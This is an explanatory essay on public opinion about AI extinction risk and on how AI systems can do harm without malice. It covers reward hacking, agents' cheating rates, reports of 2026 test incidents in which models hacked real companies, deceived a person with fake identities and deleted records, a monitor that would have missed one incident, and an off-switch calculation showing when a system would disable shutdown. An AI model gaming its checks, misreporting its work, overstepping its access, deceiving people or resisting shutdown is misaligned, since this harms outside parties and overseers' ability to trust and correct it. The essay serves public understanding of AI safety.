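The public is more wary than terrified. Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults to choose any number of feelings about advances in AI from a list. 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical".

### Direct questions about extinction

Polls that ask directly about the end of humanity get much higher numbers, but the results depend heavily on the wording. American polls in 2026 ranged from 27% (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026) to 73% (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* and a POLITICO poll, covered in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), fall between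 them. An Urdu report by Express News (2026) gives the POLITICO poll's sample size.

| Poll | Sample and date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| POLITICO, reported by Common Dreams | 2,064 US adults, published September 2026 | Risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% see a risk |
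| YouGov | US adults, March 2026 | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Jain | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May to 3 June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% say it is likely |

The top and bottom figures could both be true of the same public. Someone who says they are "concerned" may mean that they expect the event, or that they think it would be terrible if it happened. A parent can be very concerned about a one-in-a-hundred chance that a child is seriously ill without thinking it likely. Jain's question was only about likelihood, and it produced a much lower figure.

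The polls differ in other ways too. YouGov asked about any technology, which could include nuclear weapons. The two highest figures come from September 2026, after public warnings from people in the AI industry, and the Quinnipiac release mentions recent alarm about rogue AI agents. That news may have raised the numbers, but polls with different questions can't show by how much.

Headlines also distort poll results. Common Dreams wrote that 63% of Americans "fear" AI could end humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described the same poll much more calmly, as showing that about two-thirds saw a "moderate risk".

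YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 61% of American liberals were concerned in September 2026 about AI causing the end of humanity, up from 42% in 2023. Concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups can watch the same films, so fiction does not readily explain why only liberals became more concerned.

Extinction also ranks low when people can compare it with other worries. In YouGov's March survey, 84% were concerned about the effect of technology on misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about children's development, roughly twice the share concerned about the end of the human race. In August, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adults to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war, more than chose any other cause.

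Jain found a wider gap between belief and priority. Only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Jain concludes in his headline that they "don't care", which goes too far. A voter with two choices may care about AI and still choose the cost of living and healthcare. But expecting the end of humanity and ranking two other issues above it is strange, and some of these people probably don't believe it firmly.

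Support for keeping AI under control is firmer. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten American adults think it extremely or very important for the government to ensure AI stays under human control. Nearly as many gave the same priority to protecting workers, so the two concerns do not seem to compete.

### Do people expect a malicious machine?

The extinction questions don't specify how the catastrophe would happen. Quinnipiac came closest to asking about this when it had Americans choose between two concerns. It found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion.

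The public is clearly more worried about malicious use of AI than about machines acting alone. Many AI researchers and the press have the same priorities. The public's ranking is hard to reconcile with the idea that films have taught most people to fear the machine above all.

It is unclear what the 33% meant, because the question did not distinguish between malice, misalignment and malfunction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) has the same problem. It reports that most Americans worry that AI models will "act on their own to harm people", which some respondents may have taken to describe a motive and others only a result.

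Two other surveys asked about something closer to misalignment. In July 2026, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* reported that 69.5% of Americans expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful "unintended outcomes", while 51.7% expected valuable ones. The idea of unintended harm is evidently familiar, though "unintended outcomes" would also cover the side effects of a new drug.

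In California Insider's *Survey reveals growing concerns about artificial intelligence*, 76% of participating readers agreed that advanced AI systems will develop objectives that humans did not explicitly specify, and 79% expected AI systems to act against human interests at some point. Both statements resemble what safety researchers say. But the participants were readers of one publication who chose to respond, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI worries are likely to be worried already.

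Beliefs about machine minds are indirect evidence of whether people fear that AI will hate us, since hatred is a feeling. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or build AI whether AI systems are, or will become, capable of thought and consciousness. About half strongly rejected both claims, though at least a few people in each group accepted them. The survey recruited people through university mailing lists, social media and Reddit, and most respondents were European, so it can't give reliable national percentages.

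Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes research on reasoning and behaviour, compared 16 concerns about AI and found that the suffering of AI systems ranked last. It suggests that many people find AI consciousness implausible or do not think AI deserves moral concern. Only the first explanation would be evidence that people don't believe in malicious machines, since someone can think a machine is conscious and malicious without caring whether it suffers.

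Nothing in these surveys suggests that most people expect a conscious machine that hates them, but none of them asked about that possibility alongside a machine pursuing the wrong goal. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI from 2011 to 2025 in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, and were surprised to find artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, "almost absent" from the empirical work. Researchers have mostly asked about AI in general, or about uses such as healthcare and policing.

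### How the public differs from experts

In 2024, Pew Research Center asked more than 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts many of the same questions. Its report, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, found the public much gloomier overall, but the two groups agreed closely on some specific harms.

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
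| Expect AI to harm them personally more than it benefits them | 43% | 15% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about loss of human connection | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |

Among specific harms, the public and the experts differ most over jobs, a concern that has little to do with robot villains. The experts were AI researchers in general, so their optimism is weak evidence of what safety researchers think. The surveys are also more than two years old, though public concern has changed only slightly since then. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) covers a survey from 22 to 28 June 2026 that again asked how people felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. According to TechSpot, 52% were more concerned than excited.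 Pew's report does not include a new expert survey for comparison.

One expert whom Pew interviewed called it a misconception that a malicious computer scientist puts racism and sexism into a model. The expert said the bias is "completely unintentional" and comes from ignorance about where the training data originated. So the idea of harm without malice is also familiar in the study of present-day problems.

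A German study compared the groups across a wider range of futures. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) describes the study, in which Philipp Brauner and his colleagues recruited 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, mainly from Germany and the Netherlands. Each participant rated a random selection from 71 scenarios, which ranged from AI tutoring students to machines destroying humanity.

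For the preprint *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), experts and members of the public judged how likely each scenario was to come true within a decade, how risky and how beneficial it would be, and how positively they felt about it overall. On average, experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. Expected benefits influenced the experts' overall judgement about three times as strongly as risks did. The public gave risks much more weight than the experts did.

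The most relevant disagreement here was about loss of control. The public thought it likely and feared it deeply, while the experts thought it highly unlikely. Both groups saw severe danger in criminals misusing AI. These results do not fit the story that experts worry about misalignment while the public worries about villains. Participants reacted quickly to brief descriptions, and the data come mainly from early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release, so both groups may answer differently now.

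### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that they distract from the harm AI already does, such as discrimination and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested a version of that claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans.

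Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. One read five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short opening text. Another read about immediate risks, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Across the three experiments, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

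The alarming headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings rose modestly on a five-point scale, by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Participants still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points, when they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. In the third experiment, the rise was smaller and no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

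Only the second experiment produced a result that supports the critics. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, their ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi therefore conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. Their title is firmer than this conclusion, which doesn't rule out a small effect.

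The experiments measured reactions to five headlines just after people had read them, and years of news coverage could have a different effect. They also measured individuals' worries. A person can easily worry about two things at once, but parliaments have limited time and research budgets have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of how people humanise AI, also distinguishes between individuals and institutions. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible, but leaves open whether this happens in institutions.

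*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the claim that talk of extinction distracts from immediate problems, because attention to those problems has not fallen and in some cases has grown alongside such talk. This evidence is relevant but not conclusive, since attention to discrimination might have grown faster if politicians had heard less about extinction, and nobody can observe that directly.

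### A before-and-after survey at Harvard

Hearing a long argument in person might change people's views more than reading a few headlines. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after the event. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, including that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

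Of roughly 180 people present, 129 completed the first survey and 113 the second. Kestin and Soares could match the two surveys for 89 people. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies could proceed largely unimpeded.

The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the paper reports as a move from 50% to 70%. That overstates the change, because a few people crossing a boundary can move the median by a whole range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer, and 6 gave a lower one.

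This was an unusual audience, so the Harvard figures are not a reliable measure of how worried the public is. People who attend a talk about a book with that title are likely to be worried already, and 93% of them agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By comparison, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same statement in a 2023 poll, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The audience's starting estimate of 50% was also ten times the median answer of 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, though that question did not ask them to assume that companies would be unimpeded.

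They are more useful as a measure of change, though still a weak one. There was no comparison group and no later survey to see whether the effect lasted. Some people may have given higher estimates because they felt the occasion called for it, and one of the two researchers was the speaker whose persuasiveness they were measuring. The survey also had no question about how a catastrophe would happen, so a listener who left more frightened of a hateful machine would have counted the same as one who understood the argument about misalignment.

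The clearest differences were between people with different levels of prior knowledge. These groups had started with similar estimates, but of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

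## How can a system with no ill will do great harm?

The dam and the anthill illustrate harm through indifference, but they don't explain how an AI system would come to pursue something its makers never wanted. This can happen in two main ways. Developers can reward the wrong thing, or they can reward the right thing and still get a system that has learned something else. Neither requires hatred or any other feeling. The first is now a routine problem for companies that build AI agents, and it contributed to break-ins that companies disclosed in 2026, in which their models got into outsiders' computer systems during tests.

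### Rewarding a stand-in for the real aim

Training requires a score that a computer can calculate many thousands of times, but what developers want is usually hard to measure, so they reward a proxy objective instead. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for MIRI (Rogero, 2026), lists some common proxies: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and automated tests for working code. Developers use these proxies because they are often good guides.

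Suppose a company wants an AI agent to solve its customers' problems. Checking whether each problem has really been solved would be slow and expensive, so the company scores the agent on how many support tickets it closes out of 100. Here are two policies, or consistent ways of handling tickets, with invented figures:

| Policy | Tickets closed (the score) | Problems solved (the real aim) |
|---|---|---|
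| A: close a ticket only when the problem is solved | 80 | 80 |
| B: close every ticket after one standard reply | 100 | 30 |

Policy B scores 20 points more than Policy A but helps 50 fewer people. A search procedure that keeps the higher-scoring policy will keep B. Training reaches the same result more gradually, by reinforcing replies that score well. If the agent happens to close a ticket early and gains a point, it will close more tickets early in future. The calculation includes only the number of tickets closed, with no term for harming customers or for the 70 people left with unsolved problems.

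An agent's score and the number of problems it solves may rise together for a long time. An agent that began by closing 40 tickets and solving all 40 would improve on both measures as it moved towards policy A. A developer watching that stage of training could reasonably conclude that the score was a good one. The two measures diverge when closing tickets early becomes an easier way to gain points than solving harder problems.

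Improving the score can remove some ways of scoring well without solving customers' problems, but further training can find others. The company could, for example, deduct a point for every customer who complains. If all 70 dissatisfied customers complained, policy B would fall to 30 points and A would win. But another policy might close every ticket and tell customers that complaining will delay their refund. If that reduced the complaints to ten, this policy would score 90 and beat A.

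*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The early cases were mostly funny. Rogero describes a boat in a racing game that sped in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race. In another case, a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball learned to hover in front of it, which made the person judging the attempt think it had succeeded. The claw had no concept of a human, but trial and error had led it to a position that earned approval.

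In 2026, OpenAI explained why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. It had trained a model to have a "nerdy" personality, and the automatic scoring happened to give higher marks to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train further models, which made the habit stronger.

Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) compares such systems to a genie that grants exactly what people ask for and never what they meant. The comparison fits the ticket agent, if its score counts as the request, but it fits modern agents less well because they can read instructions and sometimes cheat anyway. Rogero reprints 2025 results from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. In METR's test, the rate of cheating was 80% with or without "Please do not cheat" in the prompt, and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer had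 probably intended. A literal-minded genie would have obeyed the instruction not to cheat. The models in that test are old now, but the result suggests that what training has rewarded can outweigh what a user asks for.

### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

Now suppose the company pays people to check every ticket and rewards the agent only for problems it has really solved. The score then matches the aim, but the agent can still learn the wrong thing.

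If customers in training said "thanks" whenever the agent solved their problem and never otherwise, "solve the problem" and "get the customer to say thanks" would earn identical rewards on every training ticket, so the rewards could not favour one goal over the other. An agent that had learned the second goal would look perfect until it began work and met customers who would thank it for a confident but useless answer. Its replies would still be fluent and persuasive, but it would be writing them to get thanks rather than to solve problems.

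In a modest real-world example, John Zech and colleagues trained a model in 2018 to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. According to Rogero, the model learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero counts this as reward hacking, but it fits better here because a correct diagnosis was the right thing to reward, and the hospital was a clue that happened to work in the training data. The case shows how a system can learn the wrong pattern, but not what an agent would do with a wrong goal, because the model only classified images and did not plan or act.

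Evidence about agents' goals is harder to get because developers cannot read a goal directly from a model's billions of numbers. An experiment that Rogero cites comes closer to revealing one. OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research trained OpenAI's model o3 on different assumptions about what users and developers wanted and what the automatic grader would reward, then tested what it did when human instructions conflicted with the grader. The model strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training progressed. It may have learned to aim for high scores from the grader, which matches what developers want only as long as the grader is right.

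The two problems need different solutions. A better score can fix a bad proxy, but it won't reveal a wrong goal that earns a perfect score. To find such a goal, developers need to think of situations where the right and wrong goals would lead to different behaviour, then test the system in them.

### How often current models cheat

Some of the most recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup launched at the beginning of December 2026. One of its tests, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan put each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. It counted an agent as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached a goal in a way that defeated the point, or crossed a boundary it should have respected.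 In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

Gray Swan tested 20 models. The table gives eight of the results, four of them as reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
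|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, and the three Google models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Cheating is evidently not a fixed property of language models, and developers seem able to reduce it greatly. But the percentages apply to Gray Swan's scenarios, and an agent's everyday work may offer more or fewer temptations to cheat.

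The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested older models and found that all of them tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers security exercises in which a model has to hack into a simulated system within set rules. The researchers counted any action outside those rules as cheating, "without necessarily implying deceptive intent". The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and gives a rate of 14.1% for one of them, GPT-5.4. When asked about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

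The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend, and attributes much of the difference between models to how developers train them. Two of the studies in Rogero's review found that more capable models generally cheat more, though OpenAI's GPT models were an exception in one and Anthropic's Claude models in the other. A third study found the opposite. Task difficulty may matter as much as capability, since some models that behave well on standard tasks cheat on harder versions.

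Cheating also happens outside tests. The research group Transluce found many cases in transcripts of people using coding agents where an agent exaggerated its success or weakened the checks on its work. Rogero reports that nearly 2% of the transcripts contained severe cases. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints that users posted online about misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated about four in five as negligible or minor, and 3.4% as severe. It labelled 43% as overeagerness, the most common category, and only 6% as reward hacking. Nobody has verified these complaints, and people rarely post about an agent that did what they wanted, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often agents go wrong.

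*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the argument that such a model would cause more trouble where the stakes are higher. This is an inference, but it has some experimental support. Anthropic found in 2025 that models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. It partly solved the problem by telling models during training that the hacks were allowed, so that a model using them was still following instructions. Rogero notes that this method has gaps and that the reasons it works are poorly understood.

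### Christiano's warning

While at OpenAI, Paul Christiano developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. In doing so, he helped create at least one version of the problem he now warns about. *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026) reports on the Hinton Lectures he gave in Toronto in November 2026, along with remarks by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Both men regard the method as a temporary fix because it rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for helping anyone. Hinton added that a system can produce answers people like without pursuing the goals people intended.

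In a passage quoted in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots", and that people would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary citizen is to stop the US military. If development continues as fast as possible, he thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip". He also told his audience that the most likely cause of death for most of them was "an AI accident". The systems he describes are very good at pursuing their goals, so by "accident" he seems to mean misalignment, not malfunction.

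Christiano's coin-flip estimate is one expert's judgement, and it can't be derived from cheating rates. The tests support the first part of his worry, that training can teach models to chase scores. They provide much less evidence that such models would take control, which also depends on whether a capable system would seek power. According to the summary of his interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

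### The break-ins of 2026

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can hack. In a typical test, the model must find secret information hidden in a fictional company's network. The testers usually switch off the safeguards that would block hacking in a public product and rely on keeping the model away from real systems, an approach that went wrong repeatedly in 2026.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to Rogero, the models had apparently been trying to cheat on the tests OpenAI had set them. If so, this was reward hacking, and it harmed another company.

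The disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that three models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had been able to contact had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake had left them connected. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

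Meta and Google followed with similar disclosures. One of Meta's models had exploited a weakness in another company's service (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). Google's Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May but reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). The same security firm, Irregular, was involved in the tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google, so the containment failures were less independent than they appear. Still, models from different developers all went on to attack real targets.

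AISI had its own incident in August, when some agents it had deliberately given internet access for a test took harmful action against real people and organisations. One agent, running on an Anthropic model, created fake online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. AISI's researchers did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

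### "Breakout" and recklessness

Headline writers presented these incidents as escapes: *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026), *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026), *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (Senjo, 2026), and *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). The language suggests a prisoner who wanted to get out, like Ava in *Ex Machina*.

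The headline is partly fair to OpenAI's models, which did break through a barrier, but it is misleading about the others. In the summary directly below it, Moon blames a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner, and Meta gave the same explanation for its incident. Anthropic found no case in which Claude had deliberately tried to escape. These models were trying to complete an exercise in an environment that someone had failed to close off.

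In July, Anthropic went further and called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they attacked were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment and withdrew that interpretation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

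In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers reran it from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the targets were real made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might cause real harm, but had little effect on its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

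Two other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated attacking it as part of the exercise, downloading user data and deleting records. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. An internal research model stopped by itself once it identified its target as real. Stopping may have been luck, since the model carried on in most reruns.

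Anthropic concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a task. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. This is very different from malice, but it can still be dangerous, just as a driver who speeds through a village to catch a ferry endangers people without wanting to hit anyone.

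Anthropic was judging its own products, so its conclusions need outside confirmation. It has given METR access to investigate independently. Some of Anthropic's evidence is also ambiguous. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer, and analysis of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that its statements might not always match its internal state.

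The finding about concealment also covers only Anthropic's four incidents, not AISI's, in which deception was central. According to Christiano, the agent with the fake identities lied to the code's maintainer and tried to hide what it had done. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* was more accurate in referring to "a heap of deception". But an agent can deceive someone who is in the way of its task without wishing to hurt them, and none of the published accounts describes an agent doing harm for its own sake.

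### Are these just ordinary bugs?

Some security experts think the alarm is excessive. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that the OpenAI incident was mainly a failure of containment, and that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still determine the outcome. He draws the same conclusion from Anthropic's incidents. He is right about much of this. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated, and its models got in by basic methods that better security at the target organisations might have stopped.

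But good containment limits the damage from misaligned behaviour without removing the behaviour. A capable agent may also respond to an obstacle by trying something else, which an ordinary bug does not do. The faulty trading code at Knight Capital repeated the same mistake until someone turned it off. When developers of the Qwen models blocked some of the actions their agents used to find answers online, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Programmers can fix a bug by correcting the faulty line, but no line of code tells an agent to cheat, so developers have to change the training and then test whether the agent still cheats.

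AISI points out that cheating could do more harm as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often, because they may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect. For example, a weak support agent can cheat only by closing tickets early, while a stronger one might alter the company's records or talk customers out of complaining. In one of AISI's own tests, which was accidentally impossible to solve, the model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert from outside AISI's systems. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against weaker security.

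When an AI system works autonomously, nobody may be watching at the moment when a person would object. The test runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work without a human taking a turn. Companies can use other AI systems as monitors, but these can fail too. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the targets were simulated. The number of tasks also matters. At the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test, 0.8%, agents that carried out a million similar tasks a day would cheat on 8,000 of them.

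Agents that work together can also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. On new problems, 70% of those agents cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The agents copied a shortcut that worked and needed no ill will to do so. The experiments used tasks with automated checks, so they don't show that more dangerous behaviour would spread as easily.

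Newer models seem to behave better. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The later models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true, so it is unclear what they would do to a real target. Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misalignment as serious as that of Mythos 5. The company had never run a security exercise that both mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and could not be solved within the rules.

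## Would a capable AI seek power without wanting to dominate?

Cheating rates alone can't show that an agent that closes support tickets early would go as far as taking power away from people. The argument that it might is that money, information and staying switched on help with almost any task, so a capable system with the wrong goal could have reason to pursue them at people's expense, even if it placed no value on power itself. That is hard to dispute, but whether a real system would act on such a reason depends on what else it values, what it would lose if people resisted and how sure it is of its goal. Experts disagree mostly about these conditions.

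### Intelligence, goals and means

The argument rests on two claims, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put in their standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could be highly skilled at all of these and have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal.

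Bostrom argues that a system might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty people need to grasp moral facts. He is answering the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is morally right and act on it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. We might call this man irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

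The thesis concerns what is possible, and implies only that a cleverer system need not be a kinder one. Bostrom notes that it doesn't address how easy it would be to give a system any particular goal, so it can't show that AI systems will have bad goals.

The second claim is the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal, as people pursue money. Bostrom argues that some instrumental goals would help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources.

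The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a similar argument four years earlier in *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which includes drives towards self-protection and acquiring resources. In a published talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot will try to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it could then play no more games, which is a very bad outcome by its own standards. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. Omohundro said it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", although his argument doesn't depend on human-like malice.

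Bostrom thought even the word "drive" was misleading, because it suggests that the system feels an urge. Most people have no drive to file their tax returns, but they file them because the trouble from not filing would interfere with their other plans.

He also listed exceptions that popular versions of the argument tend to omit. Software that can copy itself may have no reason to protect any one copy. Gathering extra resources may not be worth the effort if an agent lacks the technology to do it easily, or if equally powerful rivals already hold them. His most alarming conclusions are about a superintelligence without serious rivals. Such a system, if its only goal were to calculate the digits of pi, would cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced more digits, and would destroy them once that produced more. This reasoning supplies the missing support for MIRI's claim about taking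 over the world to calculate pi, but it applies only to a system that powerful and single-minded.

### The arithmetic of an off switch

The shutdown case is simple to calculate. Suppose a system, by its own scoring, gets 10 points for finishing a task and nothing if someone switches it off first. There is a 20% chance that it will be switched off. The system can disable the switch, which always works but takes time and effort that lower its score by 1 point.

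If the system leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. If it disables the switch, it gets 10 − 1 = 9. A system that always picks the option with the higher expected score will disable the switch. In general, disabling the switch gives a higher expected score whenever the chance of a shutdown multiplied by the value of the task is greater than the points lost by disabling it. Here that product is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and disabling the switch loses 1 point.

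Small changes to the example can reverse the answer:

| Change to the example | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 | 9 |
| The chance of a shutdown falls to 5% | 9.5 | 9 |
| Disabling the switch costs 3 points | 8 | 7 |
| The task is worth 100 points | 80 | 99 |
| The system has already finished the task | 0 | −1 |
| Designers deduct a further 50 points for disabling the switch | 8 | −41 |

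Nothing in these figures represents fear of death or dislike of the person at the switch. The system would treat a falling branch that threatened its power cable the same way. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily explains this logic to friends, while members of his lecture audiences have stood up "red in the face" to object.

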